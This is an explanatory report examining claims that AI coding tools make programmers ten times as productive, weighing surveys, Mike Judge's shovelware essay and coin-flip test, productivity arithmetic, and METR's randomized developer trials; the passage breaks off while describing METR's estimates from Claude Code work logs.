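# Has AI made programmers ten times as productive? Evidence from new software and new firms

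## The tenfold claim and what it predicts

AI coding tools write or change software in response to what a developer types. Autocomplete tools, which suggest the next lines of code as the developer works, became widely used first. Since 2025, many developers have moved to coding agents, which plan, write, run and revise a change over many steps. Agents also let people with no training make software by describing it and barely reading the code, a practice called "vibe coding".

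Developers, executives and investors have said that AI tools multiply a programmer's output, sometimes by ten. The multiplier is output with AI divided by output without it. Measuring it requires a unit of output (lines of code, finished features, products that people use) and a period, and most statements of the claim leave out at least one of them. Output without AI is also hard to estimate, because nobody observes what the same programmer would have produced without the tools.

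In the 1986 essay "No Silver Bullet", the computer scientist Fred Brooks argued that no single technique would make programmers ten times as productive within a decade. Brooks thought much of the difficulty lay in deciding exactly what the software should do. A tool that removed all the other work would bring a tenfold gain only if that work took up more than nine tenths of the effort. The April 2026 essay *Let's talk about LLMs* applies Brooks's argument to large language models, the AI systems behind today's tools. It matches them most closely with what Brooks called automatic programming, the generation of a program from a statement of the problem.

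### Who has made the claim

Much of the testimony from developers comes from surveys by companies that sell to them. Qodo, which makes AI code review tools, surveyed 609 developers for its *2025 State of AI Code Quality* (2025). Of these, 78% reported a productivity gain, and 17% chose "10x improvement" from a list of five answers. The next answer down was "considerable improvement", so a developer who felt four times as productive had to choose between the two. The question also didn't specify a unit of productivity.

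Other surveys report much smaller gains. Atlassian (2025), another vendor, found that 99% of developers reported saving time with AI and 68% reported saving more than ten hours a week. Saving ten hours of a 40-hour week is a multiplier of 1.33, while a tenfold gain would mean finishing the old week's work in four hours. Michigan Public's *Tech CEOs say the era of 'code by AI' is here* (2025) describes a Danish national survey in which software engineers estimated that they saved 6.5% of their time, a multiplier of about 1.07. The same article includes a more careful version of the strong claim from the developer Simon Willison, who says experienced programmers can get two to five times the productivity, sometimes more, on certain tasks.

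Executives have mostly talked about how much of the code AI would write. In March 2025, Dario Amodei, head of the AI company Anthropic, forecast that AI would write 90% of code within three to six months and essentially all of it within twelve, though programmers would still have to specify and design the software (Council on Foreign Relations, *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic*). Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, concluded in late 2025 in *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?* that the forecast had probably not come true even inside Anthropic. By January 2026 it had come closer. Boris Cherny, who runs Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code, told followers that month that AI now wrote all of Cherny's own code and "pretty much 100%" of the company's (Fortune, 2026). Cherny also reported 22 pull requests (proposals to merge a change into a project) in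 one day and 27 the day before.

The share of code written by AI doesn't measure how much more productive developers are, though. If AI writes every line but the developer spends as long checking the code as typing it would have taken, the productivity multiplier is 1.

Some executives named a multiplier, at first as a target. In October 2025 a Meta vice-president, Vishal Shah, told staff to "Think 5X, not 5%", according to 404 Media's *Meta Tells Workers Building Metaverse to Use AI to ‘Go 5x Faster’*. In an April 2026 interview that gentic.news' *Sam Altman* (2026) quotes, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, guessed that current models made coders perhaps two or three times as productive. The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy had not yet achieved a tenfold gain but sensed that he could become "10X more powerful" by combining the available tools properly. He called the failure to do so a matter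 of skill, in a December 2025 post that Ramblings of Software Craftsman's *Karpathy* (2026) reproduces.

The largest claims measure impact rather than speed. Venkat Venkataramani, a vice-president at OpenAI, told LeadDev, a trade publication, that "there are easily 1,000x engineers now". The phrase plays on the "10x engineer", an old term for someone who codes ten times as fast as their peers. Venkataramani wants to redefine the old term as someone who directs agents to ten times the impact, though "impact" could mean almost anything. The tenfold claim about AI makes a different comparison from the old term, between one person's work with and without a tool.

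Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, from June 2026, gives the most detailed account from inside a company. It reports that the company's AI model, Claude, wrote more than 80% of the code merged in May, and that the typical engineer was merging eight times as much code per day as in 2024. Anthropic called the eightfold figure "almost certainly an overstatement" of the true productivity gain. In a March poll of 130 research staff, the median respondent estimated about four times as much output as without AI, and the company thought the actual figure was somewhat lower. Yet the same document says that a company of 100 people can increasingly do the work of one with 1,000.

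### From cheap code to new products and firms

If software takes a tenth of the labor, people should make a lot more of it. Economists call this pattern the Jevons paradox: when a resource becomes cheaper to use, total use can rise so much that it outweighs the saving. Karpathy invoked it in a June 2026 post that Willison quotes, describing working software that comes "out on a tap" and his own growing demand for dashboards, visualizations and single-use apps. Starting a company should also get easier, since a founder needs less money and fewer engineers to build a first product. Some investors and executives have even predicted very small companies worth very large sums.

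That reasoning can also be applied in reverse, to infer from missing products that the gain is missing too. In 2025 the developer Mike Judge asked where the flood of "shovelware", software produced in bulk with little care for quality, was. Searls (2025) responded in *I've got your shovelware right here* by pointing out that much of Judge's data stopped around March or April of that year.

A participant in an online forum had asked a similar question in early 2025. Developers had been reporting fivefold and tenfold gains for a year or two, and the participant wanted to know what existed now that would not have existed otherwise, such as projects that had appeared suspiciously fast or an area of programming that was growing tenfold. The participant ruled out testimony, toy examples, products that merely wrap an AI model, and statistics showing more code, since the additional code might be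 bloat. The participant guessed that the overall boost was 10% to 30%.

The replies described many speedups but very few products. One developer had built a Python project of about 14,000 lines in three days and thought it would otherwise have taken at least a week, probably a month. Another made mock-ups of user interfaces about five times as fast, but mock-ups had only been a tenth of the job. The time spent on them had hardly fallen, because the developer now made them more detailed and went through more iterations. When a self-described layman reported building whole apps with AI, someone replied that millions of people could do the same, so large numbers of useful single-purpose apps should be appearing.

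Two replies challenged the premise of the question. One commenter asked whether anybody would notice a fivefold gain lasting a year, since it would produce five years of progress in one, and software in 2022 did not feel very different from software in 2017. Another replied to a developer who had halved the time a project took, asking where the savings went. They could have gone into lower prices, more projects, avoiding a hire or free time, and only some of those produce new software. A lack of visible products is therefore weak evidence against a modest gain, but stronger evidence against a tenfold gain that most programmers have had for years.

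### Four levels, and the path from code to user

Many of these people were talking about different things, because a tenfold gain can occur at four levels, and a gain at one level can almost disappear at the next. A task has a tenfold gain if a developer writes a particular script in six minutes instead of an hour. A developer has one if they finish ten times as much work in a month. A firm has one if the same staff deliver ten times as much to customers, and an industry has one if all its firms and individuals together do.

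Part of the loss happens between writing code and getting it to users. A developer saves a set of changes as a commit in the project's repository, which stores its code and history. A pull request then proposes to merge one or more commits into the main version, usually after a colleague has reviewed them. Merged changes accumulate until the team publishes a release, a numbered version for others to use. Reusable code goes to a package registry, a public catalogue such as PyPI for the Python language. Phone apps go to an app store, and a company may update its own website with new code many times a day. People then have to find the software and keep using it. AI may greatly speed up writing code without affecting whether people use the software, so a gain can shrink along the way, which this report calls attenuation.

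One reply on the forum showed how a firm can lose the entire gain. Suppose that each feature needs a day from an analyst, a day from a programmer and a day from a tester, and that the three work in sequence and finish one feature a day. If the programmer becomes ten times as fast, the firm still finishes one feature a day, because the analyst and the tester can handle no more. If the firm reorganizes so that the programmer spends the freed hours on analysis and testing, a feature takes 2.1 days of labor instead of 3, and output rises by about 40%. At Anthropic, human review likewise became a bottleneck as engineers produced more code.

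### The arithmetic

Amdahl's law, a rule from computer engineering, gives the gain for a whole job when only part of it speeds up. If coding takes a share *p* of the time and becomes *s* times as fast, the whole job becomes

1 / ((1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*)

times as fast. Dubach, in an article on AI coding tools, puts writing code at 25% to 35% of the work of developing software. Take 30%. With coding ten times as fast, the old 100 hours become 70 hours of other work plus 3 of coding, and the job goes 1.37 times as fast. Infinitely fast coding takes away the last 3 hours and gives 1.43. To reach ten this way, coding would have to fill at least 90% of the job, which is Brooks's nine tenths again. Otherwise AI has to speed up the rest of the work too, and agents that test, debug and write documentation do some of that.

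Amdahl's law assumes that the job keeps its proportions, so that each finished piece of work needs as much design and discussion as before. Real developers can do more of whatever has become quicker, as the maker of mock-ups did. Kwa (2026), a researcher at the AI evaluation nonprofit METR, calculated how much this matters. In Kwa's simplest model, known as Cobb-Douglas, total output is multiplied by *M* to the power *β*, where *M* is the factor by which the amount of code grows and *β* is the share of time spent on coding before AI. With a coding share of 30% and ten times as much code, output doubles, compared with a 1.37-fold gain under Amdahl's law. A tenfold gain in total output would take about 2,000 times as much code as before AI.

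Kwa applied the model to Anthropic's eightfold increase in merged code. If researchers spent half their time coding before AI, and AI helps only with code, their total output rises to 2.83 times the old level. This estimate barely changes when Kwa varies how well code can substitute for other work. The other half of the job can't be a strict bottleneck, though, because researchers would then have no use for more than twice the old amount of code, and they were merging eight times as much.

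This argument assumes that the additional code is worth writing, and Kwa gives several reasons why it might not be. AI may use more lines for the same function. People may also produce things they wouldn't have written by hand, such as a diagram of every dependency between the tasks in a project, or may code more because it has become fun. If AI code were 1.83 times as long as human code for the same job, a rough figure that Kwa takes from an earlier experiment, the eightfold increase would shrink to 4.4 and the estimated increase in total output would be about twofold. Kwa's central guess is about 2.5, though colleagues at METR disagree with the assumptions. Still, as a rough guide, a company with eight times as much code per person may have two or three times as much output per person.

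The effect on total output also depends on how many developers adopt AI. Suppose that all developers start out equally productive and a share *a* of them become ten times as productive in their whole job. Total output is then 1 + 9*a* times the old level. If 1% of developers make this gain, output rises by 9%, which ordinary year-to-year variation could easily hide. If those early adopters were already twice as productive as the average, output rises by 18%.

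In Judge's essay, 14% of developers claim a tenfold gain, according to dbalatero in *Veteran Developer Challenges AI Coding Productivity Claims as Exaggerated*. If those developers are ten times as productive and the rest are unchanged, the industry's total output is 2.26 times the old level. With Qodo's 17%, it is 2.53 times. An increase that large would be hard to miss. But the predicted increase is much smaller if the 14% meant only that their coding had become ten times as fast. If coding is 30% of their job, each of them is 1.37 times as productive, and the industry's output rises by 5%.

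### What to look for

Each level has its own signs, and each sign has something that can imitate it.

| Where the tenfold gain holds | What should be visible | What could look similar |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Task | Developers finish set tasks in a tenth of the time, at equal quality | Choosing tasks that suit the tool, or leaving out the time for checks and repairs |
| Developer | One person releases ten times as much finished work in the same hours | Longer code for the same function, or the same work in more and smaller pull requests |
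| Firm | The same staff ship ten times as much, or a tenth of the staff run a comparable product | Fast sales growth in a fashionable market, or work moved to contractors |
| Industry | New apps, packages, releases and firms climb far above their earlier trend, and so does use | Bulk uploads that nobody uses, or a crowd of newcomers |

Epoch AI, a research organization, looked for a sign of the second kind in the public repository of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. It had AI models estimate how long each merged pull request would have taken an experienced engineer without AI. In the second quarter of 2026, on 8% of the days when a core contributor merged work, that person merged more than 24 hours' worth, which no one could do unaided. The share was 2% a year earlier. Epoch AI treats the estimates as an upper bound on the time saved, because without AI the engineers would have built less or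 built something else.

People who can program only with AI complicate the industry row. Their baseline output is zero, so their productivity multiplier is undefined. A million of them could greatly increase the number of new apps while professional developers became 30% more productive. A count of new apps can test whether more software is appearing, but testing whether programmers have become more productive requires data on individuals.

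Flat public counts can just as easily be misread as evidence of no gain. Karpathy's single-use dashboards will never appear in a store, and neither will a bank's internal tools. A large company may use its gain to improve an existing product, which adds nothing to a count of new ones. Flat public counts are therefore compatible with a good deal of new private software, but hardly with the version of the claim in which easier coding brings a wave of new products and firms, since those have to reach the public to earn anything.

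Commits can jump within weeks of programmers getting a better tool. Releases take longer, and a new firm may need a year or more before it hires anyone. If the strong version of the claim is right, the rise should appear first in code and later in users and payrolls, without losing most of its size.

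## Mike Judge's search for a flood of new software

Mike Judge adopted AI coding tools early and was a fan of them until mid-2025. On September 3, 2025, he published *Where's the Shovelware?*, an essay that combined an experiment on his own work with charts of new software releases. It became the standard argument that AI had not produced large productivity gains, and most people who have since counted apps and repositories have responded to it in some way.

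In a passage of the essay that dbalatero quotes, Judge says he has developed software for 25 years and can't stand what is happening to the industry. He complained that companies were using the productivity claims to justify layoffs, low salaries and shorter deadlines. One reader described a manager who had cut a project's schedule to 20% of the original estimate because the firm was now "an AI-first company". To meet that schedule, the whole project, including the planning, would have to go five times as fast.

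### The argument

Judge's reasoning has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Many developers say that AI has made them much more productive, and some say ten times as productive.
2. If they were right, far more software would be coming out.
3. Counts of new software are "flat at best".
4. So the developers are wrong.

The conclusion follows if the premises hold, but most critics attacked the second premise. Its plausibility depends on the size of the gain. If the 78% of developers who Judge cites as reporting some improvement each became 10% more productive, total output would rise by about 8%, which is too little to notice on a chart of app releases. A real tenfold gain for 14% of developers, as calculated earlier, would have more than doubled total output. The absence of a flood is therefore decent evidence against a tenfold gain for the 14%, but almost none against a modest gain for the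 78%.

Judge rejected both figures, though, and wrote that "nobody is shipping more than before". He grouped modest claims with extravagant ones. A summary also titled *Where's the shovelware?* lists among his targets Google's claim that AI made its developers 25% faster. At that rate a ten-month project would take eight months, which is useful but would not produce a flood of new software.

### The coin-flip experiment

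Judge's doubts began with METR's 2025 trial, in which developers believed that AI had made them 20% faster when it had made them 19% slower. A week before reading it, Judge had told someone that AI made him about 25% faster, so he decided to find out whether that was true.

usonian (2025), who reposted part of *Where's the Shovelware?* on a discussion forum, preserves the method. Judge took a task and estimated how long it would take to code by hand. Then he flipped a coin: heads meant using AI, tails meant doing without. He recorded when he started and when he finished, and compared the actual time with the estimate. He kept this up for six weeks.

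Judge made each estimate before flipping the coin, so knowing whether he would use AI couldn't bias it. The coin flip also kept him from saving the easy tasks for one method. Poor estimates add the same noise to the results for both methods.

Measured by the median, AI slowed Judge down by 21%. The difference was not statistically significant, so chance alone could easily have produced it, and he estimated that he would need another four months of data to tell whether AI was speeding him up or slowing him down. He was confident, though, that AI had not come close to doubling his speed, because a gain that large would already have shown up.

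A rough calculation supports him. Adding four months to the six weeks would have given Judge nearly four times as much data. Uncertainty shrinks with the square root of the amount of data, so it would have roughly halved. If that would have been just enough to distinguish a 21% slowdown from no effect, then the six-week result was compatible with anything from about 17% less time with AI to about 76% more. This assumes that Judge's estimate of four months was right and that his later tasks would have varied as much as the earlier ones. A gain of 10% or 15% falls within that range, but halving the time is well outside it, and a tenfold gain is further outside still.

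An inconclusive experiment on one person can't establish that the effect is zero, even for that person, but some accounts of Judge's result treated it as if it had. jmason.ie's *Where's the Shovelware?* (2025) described the result as "absolutely 0 noticeable impact", although it then quoted Judge's caveat about chance. OSnews' *Vibecoding* reported that Judge was not one bit more productive and that the tools weren't making anyone more productive. FlowingData's *Lack of promised coding productivity with AI tools* (2025) was more careful and quoted him on the lack of statistical significance.

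Judge overreached in places too. He told developers who felt that the tools slowed them down to trust their gut, since "the data backs up what you're experiencing". His own data were too noisy to show a slowdown. He had also started the experiment because METR had found that developers' impressions of their own speed were unreliable, and this presumably applies to developers who feel slowed down as well.

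Readers also objected to assigning tasks by coin flip, because part of the skill of using AI is knowing when not to use it. Suppose that a developer's tasks all take an hour by hand, and that AI cuts half of them to 30 minutes and stretches the other half to 90. Tasks done with AI would still average an hour, so a coin-flip experiment would find no effect. But a developer who could tell the two kinds apart and used AI only on the first would average 45 minutes a task and be a third faster. The experiment therefore gives the right measure for a manager who orders staff to use AI for everything, but understates what a selective user can gain. Even so, selective use can't turn Judge's result into a tenfold gain unless AI is enormously faster on nearly all of the work.

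Another problem is that Judge recorded start and finish times, so all the elapsed time counts against the tool, even when the programmer is doing something else while the agent runs. One commenter pointed out that a coding agent may take longer than a person would and still free the person for other things. Another described running agents while cooking dinner.

### Where the survey figures come from

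Judge's 78% matches the Qodo survey, which came out three months before his essay. His 14% does not match Qodo's 17%, and Qodo's press release, *Despite 78% Claiming Productivity Gains, Two in Three Developers Say AI Misses* (2025), gives no tenfold figure. The 14% may be a slip or come from another survey, but Judge's argument works with either figure.

In Qodo's breakdown, 34.1% of respondents reported considerable improvement and 27% slight improvement, while 11.2% saw no change and 10.7% said AI had made them less productive. So about a third of the people behind the 78% claimed only a slight gain, which is consistent with the flat charts.

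Respondents who chose "10x improvement" were less likely to report better code than those who chose "considerable". Among people who used AI to review code, 69% of the tenfold group said that quality had improved, against 81% of the considerable group. Among those who didn't, the shares were 34% and 55%. Perhaps some of the tenfold group were producing a lot of code that they didn't think was very good. If so, their answers are a poor guide to how much finished software to expect.

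Judge also harshly criticized vendors' usage figures. GitHub had reported that users of Copilot, its autocomplete tool, accepted 29% of suggestions at first and 34% after six months. He took this as a sign of inefficiency and of how little practice helped. Acceptance rates are weak evidence either way, because the software counts a suggestion as accepted even if the developer then deletes it. Searls, who disagreed with Judge about most things, suspected that many developers press Tab without reading the suggestion and then waste time deleting it.

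### Steam and domain registrations

For the third premise, Judge used public data series, including new iPhone apps, domain registrations and games on Steam, the main online store for PC games. He said the work took weeks and a lot of money, and in some cases required processing tens of terabytes of data. He reported that you could not tell from the charts when developers had started using AI.

The essay's most quoted line is that we should be seeing "10,000 Tetris clones" on Steam. Paf (2025), a reader of the Linux news site LWN, doubted in *We should be seeing 10,000 Tetris clones on Steam* that anyone would notice. Paf thought that Steam vetted its games and already had plenty of low-quality ones. Another reader replied that Steam had stopped vetting games and now lets in nearly anything legal that doesn't attract too much bad publicity. A developer pays $100 to release a game, so 10,000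 clones would cost their makers a million dollars in fees. The $100 fee would discourage some people from uploading junk, but it is not much of an obstacle to someone who believes in their game.

Because Steam has open admission, its count of new games readily picks up bulk uploading but is a poor measure of productivity. One commenter looking through the newest releases found a developer who had put out ten puzzle games in a day, and those count as ten new games even if nobody plays them. The count can also miss real changes. Makers of cheap games were already assembling them from ready-made art and code before AI arrived, so if they switch to AI, the total may not change. A studio can also put AI-made material into paid add-ons for an existing game, which carry no release fee and don't count as new games. Some popular game engines, the programs in which developers assemble games, gave AI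 little to work with in 2025 because much of the assembly happens in a visual editor. Games also need art, sound and design, so a tenfold gain in writing code could leave a studio's schedule largely unchanged.

Domain names are even less closely tied to software. People register them for shops, blogs, brands and spam, or to resell them, and many never carry a working site. If Judge's chart shows the total number of registered domains, as one reader's description suggests, it is also slow to change, because the total depends on lapses as well as new registrations. If a year starts with 100 domains, and 25 are registered and 24 lapse, it ends with 101. If AI raises new registrations by 20%, to 30, the year ends with 106, which is a difference of only 5% in the total.

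AI-made websites don't always need their own domain. Services such as Lovable and Bolt, which build an app from a description, can host it at an address under the company's domain. One commenter had made more than 80 small tools and kept them on such services, on a personal machine or on the office network. Another suggested that Judge should have looked at Product Hunt, where people announce new products, because AI was much better at making web apps than phone apps and people were launching vibe-coded web apps there every day.

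Another reader objected to the source of the app-store release charts, which were images from Statista, a company that sells statistics. The underlying numbers were behind a paywall, so readers couldn't check how the compiler treated removed apps, updates or incomplete final months. This is a reason to go back to the original counts, but it doesn't show that the charts were wrong.

### Did the data stop too early?

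Critics objected most often to the timing. Searls said the tools became good only in the spring of 2025, when much of Judge's data ended. By September, coding agents had been useful for perhaps four months, and only early adopters were using them. Searls had just spoken to a manager whose team had unlimited access to Anthropic's models, yet none of its developers had used the account in August. Searls also considered an agent that can build something and check that it works far more capable than autocomplete with a chat window.

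This is a strong objection to using the charts to assess agents, but a weaker defense of the claims Judge was attacking. Qodo ran its survey in early 2025, so the respondents who chose "10x improvement" were describing the tools they had by then, and the charts cover nearly the same months. If a sixth of developers had become ten times as productive by that winter, some of the extra software should have been out by spring. A lag between writing and releasing software could hide part of the increase, but hardly all of it if the gains had been around for a year. The charts are therefore evidence against what developers were saying in early 2025, but they provide little evidence about what developers said from that summer on.

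Judge anticipated this reply and dismissed it. In a passage that marco quotes in *Why aren't you using AI to get rich?*, he wrote, "It's September 2025, and we've had these tools for years now." He allowed that the tools might be good someday, and asked for objective proof that they affected how much software people ship. By that standard, later data could change the answer.

### Gains that never reach a store

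Searls's second objection was that whether a boom is visible has no bearing on whether skilled developers are getting much more done. He argued that a single project finished faster than its developer could have managed without AI is enough to show that AI can help. His example was a program of his own that would have taken weeks by hand but took about a day to build and another to polish, with roughly three hours of his attention in all.

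If "weeks" means two 40-hour weeks, AI made Searls about 27 times as fast on that task. But he added that he would never have bothered to build the program by hand, so AI gave him an extra program rather than saving him time. He also said that the blog post about the program took him twice as long as the program itself, so the speed-up applied to only about a third of the time he spent on the two. His example shows that AI can help with some projects. It doesn't show how common such projects are, and the tenfold claim requires them to be most of a developer's work.

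Many of Judge's readers had similar stories about software that they never meant to publish. One had used AI to build a desktop program of about 28,000 lines that transcribes and sorts a video collection. Another said that a backlog of work was almost empty for the first time in nearly a decade. The owner of the 80 tools estimated that a quarter of them were in daily use. This person did not intend to publish any, because published code needs maintenance. AI had made the tools easy to write, but maintaining 80 public projects would still have taken time. None of these people measured anything, but what they describe is plausible and would leave all of Judge's charts flat.

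It also changes the claim. A developer with 20 handy private tools is better off, but the executives Judge was angry with had promised that the same staff would deliver far more, or that fewer people would deliver as much. marco thought everyone in the discussion was looking for delays in the wrong place, and quoted a programmer whose manager expected ten days' work in one day. The programmer had just spent four hours in meetings establishing that the manager had asked for the wrong job.

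### Marcus before the essay, Santo after it

The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus had made a similar argument before Judge, after, by his count, 18 months of promises that generative AI would "10x" coding. He argued that such a large gain should leave visible evidence, as an elephant leaves tracks in snow. Marcus looked for that evidence in studies of programmers, whereas Judge looked for it in new software. One study of 800 programmers had found little improvement and more bugs. Another had found a 26% gain for junior developers but only marginal gains for senior ones. Crediting the AI researcher François Chollet with the idea, Marcus wrote that a tenfold gain requires a deep understanding of the problem, which he thought generative AI lacked.

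His studies are better evidence than a flat chart because they compare programmers with and without the tool, but they are older than Judge's charts and concern weaker tools. When kmdupree posted the article, *Sorry, GenAI is NOT going to 10x computer programming*, a programmer replied that the first working version of a project had taken about 16 hours, while a hobby project of similar size had taken about 80 a few years earlier. Some of that fivefold difference may come from the additional years of experience. The programmer also thought that tenfold across the board was an overstatement.

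Jerod Santo, a software writer who had covered Judge's essay when it appeared, changed his mind less than some retellings suggest. In *The shovelware cometh*, Santo (2026) recalls finding the question "compelling" but "not necessarily convincing". His view shifted in February 2026 because of a count by Pete Goldsmith, who found that monthly posts presenting new projects on the forum Hacker News had more than doubled in a year. Santo took this as an early sign that the flood of new software was coming. He thought it was late because the tools had needed to improve, people had only just started using them, and developers are bad at shipping what they build.

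## METR's trials of how fast developers work

The METR trial that prompted Judge's doubts used much the same method on a larger scale. Between February and June 2025, 16 experienced programmers did 246 tasks from their own projects, with AI allowed or forbidden at random for each task. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) found that tasks took 19% longer when the programmers could use AI, although they believed afterwards that it had cut their time by 20%. In a second trial, which METR began that August, tasks went somewhat faster with AI, but METR doesn't trust the result because so many developers avoided working without it.

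### How the first trial worked

All 16 developers contributed regularly to well-known open-source projects, which publish their code and accept changes from outsiders. On average, the projects were ten years old and had more than a million lines of code. The average participant had worked on their project for five years and made 1,500 commits.

Each participant listed real bugs to fix and features to add, splitting up anything that would take more than two hours. They forecast how long each task would take with and without AI, and then a simulated coin flip decided whether they could use AI for it. When AI was allowed, they could use any tool they liked. Most chose Cursor, a code editor with built-in AI, running Anthropic's Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. They recorded their screens as they worked. After finishing a task, they submitted a pull request, made any changes the reviewer wanted and reported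 how long it had all taken.

METR had participants define their tasks before the coin flip because AI can inflate counts of output. When they could use AI, participants wrote 47% more lines of code per hour of forecast work. The work took 19% longer than it did without AI, so they wrote roughly 24% more lines per hour actually worked, and a manager who counted lines would have concluded that AI was making them more productive.

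Participants could also ignore the AI when they didn't expect it to help. The main objection to Judge's coin flip, that it required using AI on unsuitable tasks, therefore doesn't apply here. In the screen recordings that METR checked, participants used AI on about 84% of the tasks where it was allowed.

The confidence interval for the 19% slowdown runs from 2% to 39%, so the slowdown could have been negligible or twice as large. The raw difference was 34%, but Becker and colleagues adjusted it because the tasks with AI allowed happened to be slightly harder, judging by the forecasts. Taking 19% more time means working at 0.84 times the original speed. A tenfold gain would have cut the time by 90%, which is far from what the trial found.

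### Why the developers didn't notice

The participants had forecast that AI would cut their time by 24%, and their estimate barely changed after they did the work. The outside experts to whom METR described the trial were further off. On average, the 34 economists predicted a cut of 39% and the 54 machine learning experts predicted 38%.

The participants' forecasts correlated fairly well with the actual times, at 0.64 for tasks with AI and 0.59 for tasks without. So they could tell a long task from a short one, but they misjudged how AI affected the time tasks took. That may be because they never saw how long the same task would have taken with AI instead of without, or the reverse.

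In the recordings, participants with AI spent a smaller share of their time writing code and looking things up, and more of it writing prompts, waiting, checking the AI's output and doing nothing visible. Some told METR that working with AI took less effort, which could have made the work seem to take less time than it did. But Becker and colleagues found no clear evidence that developers were accepting slower work in exchange for less effort.

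This is a serious problem for the surveys behind the tenfold claim, which rely on the same kind of judgment. The participants believed AI had cut their time by 20%, which is a multiplier of 1.25, about one and a half times the measured one. A worker who reports saving ten hours a week is in effect reporting a multiplier of 1.33. If that estimate is off by as much as the participants' was, the worker could actually be a little slower with AI.

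The same error would only bring a reported multiplier of ten down to 6.7, so the trial doesn't show that people who report huge gains have none. But there is no reason to think the error stays the same size for larger reported gains. A developer who says a day's work would have taken two weeks without AI is guessing about a much longer period than an hour, which leaves more room for error. METR later looked into some reports of this kind.

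### What the first trial can't show

Becker and colleagues examined 20 possible causes of the slowdown and found evidence for five. One was the developers' excessive optimism, which would explain why they kept using a tool that was slowing them down. Another was that the AI was unreliable. Participants accepted fewer than 44% of its suggestions and spent 9% of their time checking and cleaning up its output. The other three were that the participants knew their projects very well, that the projects were large and complicated, and that much of what a programmer needed to know about them was not written down.

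Most of that doesn't apply to somebody starting a new app, or to a programmer who has just joined a project. Becker and colleagues said their results were compatible with large gains in both cases. The trial is therefore good evidence about experts maintaining mature software, but very weak evidence about the newcomers and single-use apps in many stories of tenfold gains.

Critics also blamed the slowdown on inexperience, because only 44% of the participants had used Cursor before. METR found a similar slowdown among those who had, and no clear improvement over the first 30 to 50 hours of use. I wouldn't put much weight on either comparison, since the average participant did only about 15 tasks and METR warned against drawing firm conclusions from subgroups.

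 Someone with a year of practice might still do much better.

Recording the developers may have improved their results with AI. Domenic, one of the participants, wrote that knowing someone would watch the recording kept him from switching to other tabs. Another participant admitted to losing much of AI's benefit in ordinary work by browsing social media long after the AI had finished. If that is common, AI's effect on speed may have been worse in everyday work in early 2025 than in the trial.

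The tools have also changed a great deal. Even during the trial, agents built on Claude 3.7 Sonnet could often write the core of a task unaided, though they tended to leave out tests and documentation. The participant with the social media habit found it plausible that AI had been a hindrance in February 2025, but much harder to believe that it still was when the results came out that summer. This person had kept some tasks out of the trial because they seemed too important or daunting to risk having to do without AI. Withholding tasks became a much bigger problem in the second trial.

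### The second trial

For the trial that began in August 2025, METR (2026) recruited ten of the original participants and 47 new ones. They worked on 143 repositories, including smaller and newer ones than before, and METR has data on more than 800 tasks. Many open-source developers had by then moved to coding agents such as Claude Code and Codex. The results came out in February 2026:

| Developers | Change in time with AI | Confidence interval | Multiplier |
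| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All 16, early 2025 | +19% | +2% to +39% | 0.84 |
| 10 returning, from August 2025 | −18% | −38% to +9% | 1.22 |
| 47 new, from August 2025 | −4% | −15% to +9% | 1.04 |

A minus sign means that tasks took less time, but METR's wording, "a speedup of -18%", is easy to misread as a slowdown. Some posts instead overstated the speedup, and Bowley (2026), in *METR's developer productivity research*, objected to claims that METR had now found an 18% productivity boost. The 18% figure comes from only ten developers, and both of the new intervals include zero.

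The second row leaves out six of the original 16 developers and covers different tasks, so comparing it with the first row doesn't reliably show how AI's effect changed over time. The new recruits worked on smaller, newer projects. If large, mature projects were part of what made AI unhelpful in the first trial, AI should have helped the recruits more than the returning developers, yet the recruits' estimated gain is lower. The intervals overlap so much that this difference could easily be chance.

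The trial's results rule out a tenfold gain on the tasks it covered. Even the most favorable end of the returning developers' interval, 38% less time, would make them only about 1.6 times as fast. The results don't rule out a tenfold gain on other tasks or for other developers.

### Who and what went missing

Becker, Rush and colleagues (2026), in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design*, called the data an unreliable signal of what AI was doing for developers. Most of the problems make AI look less useful than it was:

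| Problem | Effect on the estimated gain |
| --- | --- |
| Some developers refused to take part because they would have to do half their work without AI | Too low, because the keenest users are missing |
| Between 30% and 50% of participants held back tasks that they didn't want to do without AI | Too low, because the tasks where they expected the most help are missing |
| METR cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour | Probably too low, because fewer people would put up with working without AI |
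| Some participants didn't finish tasks that they had to do by hand | Too low if they dropped the slowest ones |
| Some worked on other things while their agents ran | Too low if they counted the waiting, too high if they left out time spent supervising |
| The finished work sometimes differed in quality | Too low if the work done with AI was better, too high if it was worse |

METR considered refusals and withheld tasks the most serious problems, and thought its estimates were probably a lower bound on the speedup. It believes that AI was speeding developers up more in early 2026 than a year earlier. It bases this mainly on conversations with participants, and described the trial data as only very weak evidence for the size of the change.

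One participant reported avoiding tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that would take 20 by hand, so the trial could not record those tenfold gains. Including even a few such tasks could greatly raise the measured speedup. Suppose that a developer submits ten tasks that each take two hours by hand, and AI cuts the time by 4%, a multiplier of 1.04. Adding one withheld task that takes 20 hours by hand and two with AI would bring the totals to 40 hours by hand and 21.2 with AI, a multiplier of almost 1.9. But this assumes that the developer would have spent 20 hours on the task without AI, and they may not have.

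In *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment*, TFD (2026) used METR's published data to look for signs of what was missing from the sample. Overall, AI cut task times by 6%. The cut was 12% on tasks where developers had predicted that AI would save at least an hour, and 5% on other tasks. For the developer who gained the most, it was 25%. TFD then assumed that half of the developers and half of the tasks were missing, and that the missing ones resembled the most favorable ones in the data. This raised the overall cut to about 20%, which would make developers 1.25 times as fast.

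TFD deliberately chose assumptions that favored AI and did not offer the 20% as a best guess. But the true figure could be higher, because the method assumes that the missing tasks resemble the best of those developers submitted, and a task that goes from 20 hours to two is very different from those. The reanalysis shows that gains varied and that developers had some idea of where AI would help, which makes METR's worry about withheld tasks more credible.

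### Estimates from work logs

If developers won't work without AI, researchers can instead estimate how long the work would have taken without it. METR (2026) tried this with 5,305 Claude Code sessions that seven of its technical staff ran in January 2026. An AI model read a condensed record of each session and estimated how long an experienced engineer would have needed for the successful parts. METR compared this estimate with the time the staff member spent, counting every ten-minute window in which they typed at least one message.

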